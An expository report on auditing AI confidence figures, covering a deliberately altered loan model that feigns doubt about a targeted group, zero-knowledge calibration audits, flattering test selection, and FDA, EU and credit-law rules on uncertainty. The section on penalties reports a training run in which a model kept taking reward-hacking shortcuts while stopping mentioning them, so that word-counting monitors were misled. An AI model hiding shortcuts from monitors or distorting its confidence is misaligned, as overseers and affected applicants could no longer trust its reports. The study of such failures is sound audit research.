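One of the models predicted whether borrowers would repay their loans. The researchers targeted people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements. This group made up 2.16% of the 9,000 test cases, or about 194 people. Overall accuracy was 91.71% before the alteration and 91.78% after it. Accuracy within the group rose from 93.61% to 93.73%. The altered model was right about these applicants slightly more often than about applicants in general, yet it reported low confidence on them. An auditor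 who tested only accuracy would find nothing wrong, even if they tested the group separately.

The alteration damaged calibration. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.0094 to 0.0292, and in the confidence band where the altered model put the group, confidence and accuracy differed by 0.1135. An audit that allowed an overall ECE of up to 0.05 would pass this model. Rabanser and colleagues suggest 0.01 to 0.03 as a realistic tolerance, and the model would also pass at 0.03. An audit that limited the gap in each band to 0.10 would fail it.

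The ECE misses the problem because it weights each gap by the number of cases. Even if the model understated its accuracy on the targeted group by 40 percentage points, the group would add at most 0.0216 × 0.40, or about 0.009, to the ECE. The actual rise was 0.020, so the alteration probably also changed other applicants' confidence figures. Rabanser and colleagues note that the model's confidence tends to fall somewhat for cases just outside a targeted group. A lender that avoided this side effect would raise the ECE even less.

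The band-by-band figure also understates the gap between confidence and accuracy for the targeted group, because a band contains other applicants too. Suppose the altered model reports 60% confidence on the targeted applicants and is right about 94% of them, and the same band contains twice as many other applicants, for whom 60% is accurate. The gap is 34 points for a third of the band and zero for the rest, an average of about 11 points. An auditor who tested the targeted group alone would find the full 34-point gap. The model would be right about roughly 182 of the 194 applicants in that group, compared with 116 if the 60% were accurate. Chance could not plausibly explain the difference, but the auditor would first have to think of testing that group.

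Rabanser and colleagues also tried cruder and milder alterations of the loan model. The last column of the table shows how much the targeted group's confidence figures overlapped with everyone else's, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap).

| Version | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy, targeted group | ECE | Gap in the affected band | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.71% | 93.61% | 0.0094 | – | – |
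| Crudest | 90.96% | 51.34% | 0.0138 | 0.0254 | 0.12 |
| Main version | 91.78% | 93.73% | 0.0292 | 0.1135 | 0.12 |
| Milder | 91.76% | 93.68% | 0.0201 | 0.0728 | 0.28 |
| Mildest | 91.81% | 93.88% | 0.0153 | 0.0419 | 0.49 |

Both milder versions would pass the 0.10 limit. They would also be less useful to the lender, because when the figures overlap, any threshold that sends the targeted group to review also sends many other applicants there. But an auditor can't count on every alteration that passes having this weakness. In another experiment, the researchers altered a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year, targeting married people in professional jobs. The main version of that alteration had an overlap of only 0.19, and its gap of 0.0916 would still have passed.

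The crudest version would easily pass a calibration audit. Its predictions for the targeted group were little better than chance, so its low confidence matched its accuracy. A test of accuracy within that group would catch the problem, even though overall accuracy fell by less than one point. An auditor therefore needs to test both accuracy and calibration on the same groups.

### An audit that keeps the model secret

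A lender may refuse to hand over its model because the model is a trade secret. If the lender runs the test itself, it can make up the results. Rabanser and colleagues propose to address this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic procedure that lets one party prove to another that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data.

Cryptographers could already prove in this way that a figure came from a particular hidden model. This does not solve the problem by itself, since the false doubt really does come from the altered model. The lender also has to prove that the model is calibrated, and the audit combines the two proofs:

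1. The auditor sets the number of confidence bands and the largest gap that any band may have. Both are public.
2. The lender commits to a model. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: the auditor can't see inside, and the lender can't swap the contents.
3. The auditor supplies a reference set, with the true outcome of every case.
4. The lender runs the model on each case and proves that the prediction and the confidence figure came from the committed model.
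5. The software sorts the cases into bands. For each band it keeps hidden totals of the cases, their confidence figures and the right predictions, and compares average confidence with accuracy.
6. The auditor learns whether every band was within the limit, and nothing more.

The commitment rests on simple algebra. For each hidden number x, the lender holds x and a tag M, while the auditor holds two secret keys, K and Δ. They satisfy

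M = K + Δ × x.

Suppose x is 3, K is 5 and Δ is 7, so that M is 26. To pretend later that x was 4, the lender would need to produce the tag 33, which it couldn't work out without knowing that Δ is 7. Real keys come from a range so large that guessing is hopeless. The auditor doesn't see M until the lender opens the commitment, so it can't learn anything about x from the keys before then.

The two sides can add hidden numbers without opening them, because adding two tags gives the right tag for the sum:

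M₁ + M₂ = (K₁ + K₂) + Δ × (x₁ + x₂).

Multiplying hidden numbers takes extra messages between the two sides. Checking calibration adds little work because the totals for each band are sums. Most of the work is in running the model, since a neural network does so many multiplications.

In a test where one laptop ran both sides of the check, each reference case for the loan model took 0.42 seconds and 2.79 megabytes of messages. At that rate, checking 1,000 cases would take about 7 minutes and 2.8 gigabytes, and checking all 9,000 would take about an hour and 25 gigabytes. For a larger model that predicts people's ages from photographs, the researchers estimate 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes per case, so 1,000 cases would take nearly 4 days and 1.27 terabytes.

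An audit of this kind is practical for a bank's loan model. It would take far more computation for a language model, because even small language models have billions of parameters, while the image model has about 25 million. Rabanser and colleagues suggest spreading the work over several machines or using fewer reference cases.

With fewer cases, an audit is more likely to miss the altered model. A random sample of 1,000 applicants would include only about 22 members of the targeted group. If they made up a third of their band, as in the example above, the band would hold about 65 cases, and the measured gap would have a standard error of about 6 points. Because the true gap of 11 points is barely over the limit of 10, the altered model would pass roughly four times in ten. The auditor can catch it more often by deliberately including more people from groups that a lender might want to avoid.

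### What a pass or a fail proves

A pass is evidence only about the kinds of cases in the reference set. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the targeted group from their reference sets, the alteration became steadily harder to detect. With the whole group gone, the model was still slightly underconfident in neighbouring cases, but an auditor could easily mistake that for ordinary error.

Covering the right people is particularly difficult in lending. A reference case needs a known outcome, and only people who received a loan can repay it or default. If the lender's scheme worked, few of the targeted applicants received loans, so its recent records will contain few outcomes for them. The auditor might have to use loans from before the scheme or from other lenders. The proof can also work with a reference set that the lender supplies and keeps hidden. This requires fewer resources,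 but the auditor must trust the lender to choose representative cases, which would defeat the purpose if the lender is a suspect.

The lender also has to commit to a model before it sees the reference set, or it could adjust the model to pass on exactly those cases. Even then, it could commit to a model that doesn't report false doubt, pass the audit and use a different model on real applicants. To prevent this, the lender would have to prove for each real decision that the confidence figure came from the model it had committed to. This would take around half a second per applicant, which seems practical.

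Failing the audit does not prove that the lender did anything wrong. A model can be miscalibrated by accident, perhaps because the mix of applicants has changed since the developer trained it. Rabanser and colleagues say that a failure should only prompt further investigation. Bands with few cases also produce false alarms. If a band holds 50 cases at 60% confidence, a perfectly calibrated model has an 11% chance of showing a gap of more than 10 points.

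The auditor would have to look elsewhere for the cause, because the proof does not show which band failed or whether confidence was too high or too low. The auditor could rerun the audit on separate groups of applicants to help find where the problem lies, and on an earlier version of the model to help find when it began. If confidence had dropped for one group after an update that changed little else, the auditor would have good reason to ask the lender for an explanation. Whether the doubt was deliberate makes little difference to the applicants, who go through the extra review either way.

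### Overstated confidence and flattering tests

Companies that sell AI systems usually have more reason to overstate confidence than to understate it. High confidence makes a product look good, and an operator that sends low-confidence cases to human reviewers saves money when there are fewer such cases. Banks are similarly tempted to understate the chance that borrowers will default. Rabanser notes in his doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), that manipulated confidence can hide errors as well as deny people a service. The audit described above can also detect overstated confidence, because it measures the size of each gap whether confidence is too high or too low.

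A limit of 10 points is much too loose at the top of the scale, though. A system that states 99% confidence and is right 90% of the time passes with a gap of nine points, but it makes ten times as many errors as its stated confidence implies. For the highest band, an auditor could instead require that actual errors be no more than, say, twice the implied number. Like any check on very high confidence, this requires many cases.

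A company can also leave the system alone and choose a flattering test. Suppose a system overstates its accuracy by 20 points on hard cases and by 1 point on easy ones. On 1,000 hard cases its ECE is 0.20. If the company adds 4,000 easy cases to the test, the ECE falls to

(1,000 × 0.20 + 4,000 × 0.01) / 5,000 = 0.048,

which is just under a limit of 0.05. Every number in the company's report would be true.

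Running several tests and publishing the best one has a similar effect. Suppose a system states 90% confidence on every answer but is right 85% of the time. On a test of 100 questions, it has about a 16% chance of getting at least 89 right, which would make it look almost perfectly calibrated. If the company runs ten such tests, the chance that at least one comes out this well is over 80%. The company can also vary the bands, marking rule and prompt to get more results to pick from.

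A zero-knowledge proof does not protect against any of this, because it shows only that someone did the arithmetic correctly on the cases supplied. It would help if the auditor chose the cases and the measures, and fixed both before anyone saw a result. The measures should cover discrimination as well as calibration.

People can also dispute published scores when nobody has shown any manipulation. *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) reports that after Google released Gemini 4 with impressive benchmark results, some people claimed it struggled in real use, and Google stood by the model. A customer could learn more from testing the model on a reference set drawn from the customer's own work than from either side's assurances.

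### Penalties and what they teach

A regulator might penalise misleading confidence figures, and a developer might do the same in training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) suggests how such a penalty can go wrong. During training, models sometimes find shortcuts that earn a high reward without doing the task as intended. For the report, Google analysed an existing training run to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning, the working it produces before its answer.

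Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main passage. The run was small and did not feed into any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number left unmentioned roughly quadrupled. Anyone monitoring the model by counting suspicious words would have seen a large apparent improvement.

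In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the training process, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. Google treats this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions, though two runs are limited evidence.

When training discourages a model from writing about shortcuts, the model can comply by writing less about them while still taking them. A penalty for expressing doubt would have the same flaw. Suppose a developer scores confidence with the Brier rule, under which honesty pays best, but adds a small charge k × (1 − c) to discourage hesitation, where c is the stated confidence. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected penalty is

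(c − p)² + p(1 − p) + k(1 − c),

which is lowest at c = p + k/2, as long as that does not exceed 1. With k at 0.2, the best policy for a system with a 70% chance of being right is to state 80%. A legal rule could have the same effect. If a company had to pay more whenever its system had recorded doubt before an error, the company would gain by having the system record less doubt.

This argument applies only to some penalties on confidence figures. The Brier penalty that Damani and colleagues used in training compares the stated confidence with whether the answer was right, so a model can't reduce it just by changing what it says about itself. A penalty for mentioning shortcuts involves no such comparison. Extending this argument from written reasoning to confidence figures also relies on analogy. Still, a penalty tied to outcomes depends on accurate marking. If the marker accepts plausible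 wrong answers, training will reward high confidence in them.

Penalties that depend on an evaluator's opinion fall between these two cases. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) lists overconfidence among the harmful tendencies that the company tests for. In training, xAI has a language model judge how severe an undesirable behaviour is and reduces the reward accordingly. If an evaluator of this kind goes by tone, the model being trained may learn to sound more modest without its confidence matching its accuracy any better. An auditor should therefore ask for calibration results from before and after the training, because a more cautious style doesn't show whether calibration has changed.

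### How financial auditors treat management's word

Financial auditors have long had to decide how much to rely on what a company says about itself. At the end of an audit, managers sign written representations, which confirm, for example, that they have given the auditor all the relevant information. The international standard on these statements is ISA 580. Under the version from Britain's Financial Reporting Council, *ISA (UK and Ireland) 580* (2009), they are necessary audit evidence but are not sufficient on their own for any of the matters they cover. Even a reliable statement does not reduce the other evidence the auditor has to collect. New Zealand's version, XRB's *ISA (NZ) 580*, has the same rule, as does *Written representations in an ISA audit*, a guide from ICAEW, an English accountants' institute.

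The standard also requires the auditor to try to resolve any conflict between the managers' statements and other evidence. If that fails, the auditor must reconsider the managers' competence and integrity, and decide how this affects the reliability of their other statements and of the audit evidence in general.

The rule applies well to AI systems. A confidence figure is a system's statement about its own output, so an auditor can use it only alongside tests against known outcomes. If those tests contradict the figures, the auditor should also be more wary of the system's other reports about itself, such as its explanations and refusals.

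The reasons for requiring management's statements apply less well to AI systems. Auditors need those statements partly because some facts, such as what a company intends to do with a building, may be impossible to establish without asking, but they can usually check whether a system's answer was right without asking the system. The FRC's guidance for judging managers' stated intentions is closer to a calibration test, since it tells auditors to consider, among other things, whether the company has carried out its stated intentions in the past. ISA 540, the standard on accounting estimates, similarly has auditors compare earlier estimates with what happened.

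Unlike models, managers are also responsible for what they sign. An auditor can question them, and they may face consequences for a false statement. An auditor could therefore ask the provider's managers to sign a statement about the model's confidence figures, for example that on last year's loan applications the figures matched actual repayment to within five points in every band and for every age group. The auditor would still have to test the claim, but it would be specific enough to test, and a named person would be answerable for it.

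## Medical devices: what makers must disclose about uncertainty

Makers of medical devices already make written claims about accuracy, and regulators review many of these claims before the devices are sold. The claims can cover uncertainty about average performance, because a maker who has tested an AI system on a few thousand patients can't be sure that it will do equally well on others. They can also cover uncertainty about a single result, such as how likely it is that a particular patient has the disease. Regulators ask for much more about average performance, but an AI system's statement of confidence is about a single result.

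### One test, two uncertainties

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices for sale. Its draft guidance for makers, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), contains a sample public summary for an invented program that screens people for "Disease X" using a ten-second electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. In the summary's invented study, 5,000 of 25,000 patients had the disease.

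| Program's message | Patients with the disease | Patients without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease X present, seek further evaluation | 4,200 | 3,400 | 7,600 |
| Disease X not likely | 800 | 16,600 | 17,400 |

The program found 4,200 of the 5,000 cases, so its sensitivity (the share of real cases that a test detects) is 84%, with a 95% confidence interval from 82.9% to 85%. The interval shows how precisely the study measured the program's average sensitivity. A doctor cannot use it to judge how uncertain the program's result is for a particular patient.

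A doctor looking at a positive result needs the test's positive predictive value, which is the share of patients with a positive result who have the disease. Here that is 4,200 of 7,600 patients, or 55%, with an interval from 54.1% to 56.4%. If the maker tested a hundred times as many patients, the interval would shrink to about a quarter of a point, but a patient with a positive result would still have only a 55% chance of having the disease.

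Even the 55% is an average over patients whose risks may differ widely. Half of the positive results could have come from patients with an 80% risk and half from patients with a risk of about 31%. Both groups would get the same message, because the program analyses how likely the disease is but shows the user only one of the two messages above, or an error message if the recording is unsuitable.

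The figure also depends on how common the disease is. The positive predictive value is

(prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)),

where specificity is the share of healthy people whom the test correctly clears, here 83%. With a prevalence of 20%, as in the study, this gives 55%. In a clinic where 5% of patients have the disease, it gives 21%, assuming that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The published interval of 54.1% to 56.4% is no protection against this, because it allows only for chance in sampling patients like those in the study.

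### What FDA recommends

FDA issued the draft on 7 January 2025. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed the final version as a second-tier priority. The guidance was still a draft on 2 October 2026, when Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that FDA had made the final version a top priority for the following 12 months. Even the final version will not bind makers, who may use any other approach that satisfies the law. But they have good reason to follow it, because FDA can ask for more information before it authorises a device.

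Several of the recommendations concern uncertainty, and they differ in who gets to see the answer.

| What FDA recommends | Where the maker puts it | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence intervals on all performance estimates | Labelling, for users | Average performance |
| Explanation of any calibration of the model's output | Software description, for FDA | How the maker adjusted the scores |
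| Repeatability and reproducibility, where feasible | Test results, for FDA | Whether the same patient would get the same result again |
| Calibration analysis, for some prognostic tools | Test results, for FDA | Whether predicted risks match outcomes |
| Statistical confidence of predictions, where applicable | Public summary | Not specified |

FDA recommends that makers report a confidence interval for every performance estimate. It also advises them to set a target in advance and, in the main analysis, to compare it with the relevant end of the interval rather than with the estimate itself. In the sample summary, the lower end of the interval for sensitivity had to reach 75%. A device that detected 80 of 100 cases would have an estimated sensitivity of 80%, but its interval would start at about 71%, so it would miss the target.

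The advice on calibration is weaker. A maker should explain "any calibration of the model output", but a maker that never calibrated its scores has nothing to explain. For prognostic tools, which predict how a patient's health will develop, FDA lists calibration analysis among the methods that makers "may need", but links the methods with "and/or". A maker could therefore argue that it is enough to show discrimination, which is how well the tool ranks patients by risk. A tool can rank patients perfectly and still report twice the true risk for each of them.

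FDA's reviewers also want to know how uncertain a device's outputs are, and FDA suggests that makers could measure this by testing the same patient repeatedly and can report the standard deviation of a probability score across the repeats. This is useful, particularly for an app that photographs skin with an ordinary phone, where a change of light might change the answer. But it doesn't test calibration. FDA notes that these studies do not measure the patient's true condition, and a device can give a patient a score of 0.8 every time even if only half of the patients with that score have the disease.

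The answers used for marking can be uncertain too. If they come from the opinions of several doctors, FDA recommends that the maker report how much the doctors disagreed and how it handled doubtful cases. An auditor of a language model would benefit from the same information, given how much the marking rule changed measured accuracy in Kim and Kang's experiments.

Other parts of the draft would make it harder for makers to choose a test that favors their device. Under the draft, makers should write their analysis plan before the study starts, keep the test data away from the developers and justify any repeated test. FDA suggests that data from at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. If the maker has changed the model since the test, it should describe the changes and their likely effect on safety. These steps would make a calibration result much more credible, though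 none of them is specific to confidence figures.

FDA recommends reporting results by sex, age, race, hospital and equipment, but a study needs enough patients for a firm conclusion about a group only if the maker makes a specific claim about that group. Results for small groups can therefore be very uncertain. In the invented study, 0.3% of patients, or 75 people, were Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islanders. If a fifth of them had the disease, the group's sensitivity of 83.6% would rest on about 15 cases, and its confidence interval would run from roughly 60% to above 95%. For white patients, with about 3,775 cases, the interval would extend only about one point either way. The two sensitivities look almost equally reliable without their intervals, but FDA's sample has only placeholders for the intervals for these groups.

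The draft also does not suit language models well. Its suggested measures work for yes-or-no results, risk groups and numerical scores, but would give a maker little help in checking a chatbot's "I'm fairly sure". In August 2026, the FDA issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). Taylor says that drafting guidance on such devices is another of the agency's top priorities.

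### Cases that a device turns away

Some devices reject poor recordings or photographs. This resembles abstention, although the stated reason is poor input quality rather than low confidence in the answer. The FDA warns that such a filter can make a device look better than it is, because an image rejected as "low-quality" may really be a difficult case.

Suppose 1,000 patients with a skin disease photograph it. The program detects 95% of 800 clear cases and half of 200 difficult ones, so it finds 860 in all, a sensitivity of 86%. The maker then adds a filter that rejects 150 of the difficult photographs. The program finds 785 of the remaining 850 cases, so its measured sensitivity rises to 92%, even though it is no better at detecting the disease and 150 people who have the disease get no result.

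The FDA suggests that makers report the share of cases rejected and recalculate performance as if the model had got all of them wrong. In the example, that gives 785 out of 1,000, or 78.5%. The true figure without the filter was 86%, so the calculation understates performance, but it removes any advantage from rejecting difficult cases. The rejection rate and the recalculated performance would be useful for any system that refuses to answer when its confidence is low. Without them, a customer can't tell whether high accuracy comes from a good model or from a high rate of refusal.

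### What the public can see

FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for most devices it authorises. In the draft, FDA recommends that the summary for an AI device describe the "statistical confidence level of predictions", where applicable. A maker could read this as a request for the reliability of individual results, or only for confidence intervals around average performance. The sample summary supports the second reading, since it gives intervals for sensitivity, specificity and predictive values but no calibration plot and no probability for any patient.

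The sample summary also shows how easily a reader can pick up the wrong number. FDA authorises many devices because they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and the summary includes a table comparing the new program with the existing one. The table gives the new program's sensitivity as 87%, a figure from the developer's own data. The independent study found 84%. Both figures appear in the summary, but someone who read only the table would see only the higher one.

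The FDA may have seen much more evidence than a device's public summary contains. These summaries leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and a maker may have sent the agency a full calibration analysis without mentioning it in the summary. An auditor who finds no calibration analysis there should ask the maker for one before concluding that none exists. Patients and most hospitals, however, may only ever see the summary and the labelling.

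This information is especially important for risk scores. The Sepsis ImmunoScore, a Prenosis program that the FDA authorised in 2024, estimates the risk that a hospital patient has sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or will develop it within 24 hours. It combines up to 22 measurements into a score and places the patient in one of four risk categories. Category names such as "medium" and "high" show which patients are at greater risk, but not how likely sepsis is.

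That chance depends partly on how common sepsis is among the patients a hospital tests. Suppose a category multiplies a patient's odds of sepsis by four. If 20% of the patients tested have sepsis, the odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, which is a 50% chance. If 10% have it, the same category means a 31% chance. A hospital that wants to treat the categories as probabilities has to compare them with outcomes among its own patients, and repeat the comparison when its mix of patients changes.

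Makers won't necessarily monitor a device's performance at a hospital after sale. The FDA encourages them to do so, but generally does not require a monitoring plan in applications that rely on equivalence to an existing device. In the sample summary, the maker's software recalculates performance at each site every six months and sends an automatic email if the results are out of range. A hospital could ask for the same service in its contract, including checks of calibration.

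### How a probability could change a product's legal status

These recommendations apply only to software that counts as a medical device. Under guidance that FDA issued in 2022, reporting a probability could be enough to bring software under regulation.

In 2016, the US Congress excluded some software that helps health professionals make decisions from the legal definition of a device. The software has to meet four criteria:

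1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns such as a continuous heart recording.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, certain test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional or offers recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

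In its September 2022 guidance, FDA interpreted the third criterion as excluding software that gives a specific output or directive, such as a "risk probability or risk score for a specific disease." A list of possible diagnoses met the criterion, even one in order of priority. A developer could therefore show a doctor that one disease ranked above another, but had to leave out the probabilities to stay within the exemption. An ordered list may separate likely from unlikely diagnoses well, but nobody can check its calibration because it contains no probabilities.

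FDA's concern was automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. It argued that people are more likely to accept a single answer than to choose uncritically from a list. This worry is reasonable for a program that displays only "sepsis", but less convincing for one that displays "sepsis, 30%", which means the patient probably doesn't have it. But a number can look more scientific than it is, and regulation at least gave FDA a chance to check it.

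FDA published the replacement, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, on 6 January 2026 and reissued it later that month. Gonzalez and Newberger, two lawyers, report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that FDA deleted the statement about risk scores and did not seek public comment before publishing. FDA did not declare that risk scores meet the third criterion, and it still holds that a specific output fails it. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules, which lawyers call enforcement discretion.

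*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley, describes the change as allowing software with a single recommendation to fall outside the definition of a device. FDA's own explanation supports Gonzalez and Newberger's narrower reading. In their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA officials Faruq and Deoras state that such software fails the third criterion and that the agency is choosing not to enforce the rules. The distinction matters to makers because FDA could start enforcing the rules without any change in the law.

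The officials' examples show where FDA now draws the line for predictions.

| What the software predicts | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Future heart and circulatory events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Does not intend to enforce |
| The same, with genetic data of no established relevance | Regulates |
| The same events, but within the next 24 hours | Regulates |
| Death or complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Does not intend to enforce |
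| Death during surgery or the hospital stay, from near real-time measurements | Regulates |
| Hospital admission for heart failure, from daily readings | Regulates |
| Sepsis or stroke, with an alarm or alert | Regulates |

Urgency explains much of the pattern. A doctor planning a transplant has time to question a risk estimate, while one answering a sepsis alarm may not. But 24 hours and 90 days are far apart, and Gonzalez and Newberger point out that FDA has not explained which time frames qualify. Developers must also work out which inputs have a sufficiently established connection to the disease.

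The condition that only one option be clinically appropriate is harder still to apply. According to an article in the National Law Review, FDA has not explained how it will judge this. The condition makes sense for a recommended antibiotic, but a 12% risk of a heart attack isn't a treatment option, and several responses to it may be reasonable. FDA's examples show that some risk scores qualify, but they don't provide a general test for recognising them.

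The change removes a reason to hide probabilities, but makers covered by the discretion no longer have to send FDA evidence that those probabilities are calibrated, so the agency has no review to summarise for the public. FDA still recommends that the software or its labelling describe the clinical validation results and give relevant information about the patient, including what is unknown. Gonzalez and Newberger think FDA had sometimes been too conservative about low-risk software, but they warn that risk scores may endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them. A hospital buying an unregulated score should ask for calibration results itself.

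### Limits of accuracy in Europe

Annex I of the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 legally requires diagnostic devices and devices with a measuring function to be accurate, precise and stable enough for their purpose. Their makers must state the limits of accuracy. Many AI devices must also comply with the EU AI Act.

The rule is easy to apply to a thermometer. If the maker states an accuracy of plus or minus 0.1 degrees, the user can apply those limits to each reading. A program that sorts patients into "disease" and "no disease" has no such margin, since each result is either right or wrong. Its maker can give the sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, but these intervals describe the program's average performance across patients, not the uncertainty of a single result.

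A risk score is somewhere in between. Its maker could state, for example, that predicted and observed risks differed by no more than three points in each band. This would be closer to the thermometer's limits, but it would still describe groups of patients rather than individuals. Annex I doesn't specifically require such a statement, but a regulator could reasonably ask for one when a device displays a percentage, because a doctor will read it as a measurement.

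### The likeliest answer and the risk

Many programs report only the most likely answer, which may not be enough to decide what to do. Suppose missing a disease does nine times as much harm as an unnecessary follow-up test. By the same arithmetic as for abstention, follow-up is then worthwhile whenever the patient's chance of having the disease exceeds 10%. A program that reports only whichever is more likely, "disease" or "no disease", will report "no disease" for a patient with a 40% risk, even though that patient needs the test.

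A doctor needs to know the probability of a dangerous condition even when it isn't the most likely diagnosis, so a confidence figure for the most likely diagnosis isn't always enough. Suppose a program examines skin lesions from two patients and reports "harmless mole, 60%" for both. For the first patient, the remaining 40% is divided among other harmless conditions. For the second, 30 of those 40 percentage points are for melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Both reports may be perfectly calibrated, yet only the second patient urgently needs a biopsy.

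A device can instead apply a threshold chosen by its maker, as the Disease X program appears to do. The threshold reflects the maker's judgement of how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. Of the 17,400 patients the program classified as unlikely to have the disease, 800 had it, a risk of 4.6%. A doctor who would order a follow-up at a risk of 3% would have to order one for these patients too, so the program would not help that doctor decide. If it showed individual risks, the doctor might separate patients at 1% from those at 15%.

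Decision curve analysis, one of the methods that FDA lists for risk scores, measures this effect. For a doctor who acts when the risk exceeds t, it calculates

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t),

where n is the number of patients. Each false alarm counts against the device according to how much the doctor minds false alarms. For a doctor with a threshold of 10%, the Disease X program has a net benefit of 0.153, compared with 0.111 for ordering a follow-up for everyone. At a threshold of 3%, the program scores 0.164 and follow-up for everyone scores 0.175. The same device, with the same sensitivity and confidence intervals, is useful to one doctor and worse than useless to the other.

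There is still a reasonable case for fixed thresholds. The maker can test one rule on thousands of patients and report how often it fails. Doctors who receive a probability may each act at a different level, including levels at which nobody has checked the calibration. Checking calibration for very low risks, as for very high confidence, takes thousands of cases. A sensible compromise is to show both the tested recommendation and the predicted risk, along with the range over which the maker has compared predicted risks with outcomes.

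### What clinicians do with the figures

Doctors can misread even simple test statistics. In a 1978 study, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard's teaching hospitals about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test for it with a 5% false-positive rate. They asked how likely it was that someone who tested positive had the disease. The answer is about 2%, because roughly 50 healthy people test positive for every sick one. Eleven of the 60 got it right, and the most common answer was 95%. Labelling that lists sensitivity and specificity but leaves the doctor to work out the chance of disease can lead to the same mistake. FDA's sample summary is better because it states in plain language that screening 1,000 patients would produce 168 true positives and 136 false ones.

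A probability for the individual patient avoids that calculation, and its form seems to affect how much it helps. *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl and colleagues, 2020) tested clinicians diagnosing images of skin lesions with various kinds of AI support. When the program showed a probability for each possible diagnosis, the share of correct diagnoses rose from about 64% to 77%. Showing only the probability that the lesion was malignant brought no such improvement, though the task was to name the diagnosis, and a single risk figure might still help in deciding on a biopsy. Faulty AI advice also misled clinicians at every level of experience, including experts.

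*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which giving radiologists an AI system's predicted probabilities did not uniformly improve their diagnoses. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own. They also treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same X-ray. If both judgments rest on the same shadow, their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate findings would be. Better calibration of the AI's probabilities would not correct either mistake.

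The two experiments involved different tasks and displays, so their results don't really conflict. Together they suggest that a maker can't assume an accurate figure will lead to good decisions. FDA similarly recommends assessing the "human-AI team" where a person makes the final decision. For AI that helps doctors interpret images, the main evidence is usually a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the device. FDA also recommends checking whether users can understand the output and apply it in real clinical decisions.

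A reader study could test how doctors respond to the confidence display, which a calibration plot can't show. One group of doctors would see only the program's answer, while another would also see the probability. The researchers would compare how often each group followed wrong advice and how often it rejected correct advice. If the display works as intended, doctors should question the program more often when its confidence is low, and the program should be wrong more often in those cases.

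## Credit scoring: what lenders must tell applicants

A credit score goes to the lender, and applicants often learn of it only after a refusal, whereas a doctor sees a medical device's accuracy figures and can question them. US and EU law both give a refused applicant the right to an explanation. Neither clearly requires the lender to say how uncertain the score is, although a few words in a new EU directive come close to requiring it.

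Suppose Maria applies to a US lender for a $10,000 loan. She has a steady job, but her only credit card is eight months old, so she has what lenders call a thin file. The lender's scoring system awards points for facts about each applicant and rejects anyone with fewer than 210, so it rejects Maria, who gets 160.

### Reasons for a refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, implements it through Regulation B. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the main reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. The reasons must be specific, and saying that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. "Our model was not confident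 enough" would probably also be too vague, since it leaves out the facts about the applicant that led to the refusal.

The agency's official interpretation, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, describes one acceptable way to choose the reasons. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed. With invented numbers, Maria's comparison might look like this:

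| Factor | Maria's points | Average among those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 15 | 45 | 30 |
| Number of accounts | 25 | 45 | 20 |
| Income | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Late payments | 70 | 65 | None |

The lender would list the length of Maria's credit history first, then the number of accounts and perhaps her income. It doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so she would get the same reason in two very different situations. People with short histories may default more often, in which case the lender has good evidence that she is a high risk. Or they may differ so much from one another that the system can't tell good risks from bad.

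Some reasons lenders give, such as "insufficient credit references", suggest that information was missing. A lender that counts only references from banks and similar institutions should instead write "insufficient bank references", according to the instructions for the regulation's sample forms in CustomsMobile's copy. Maria would then know what was missing, but not how unsure that left the lender.

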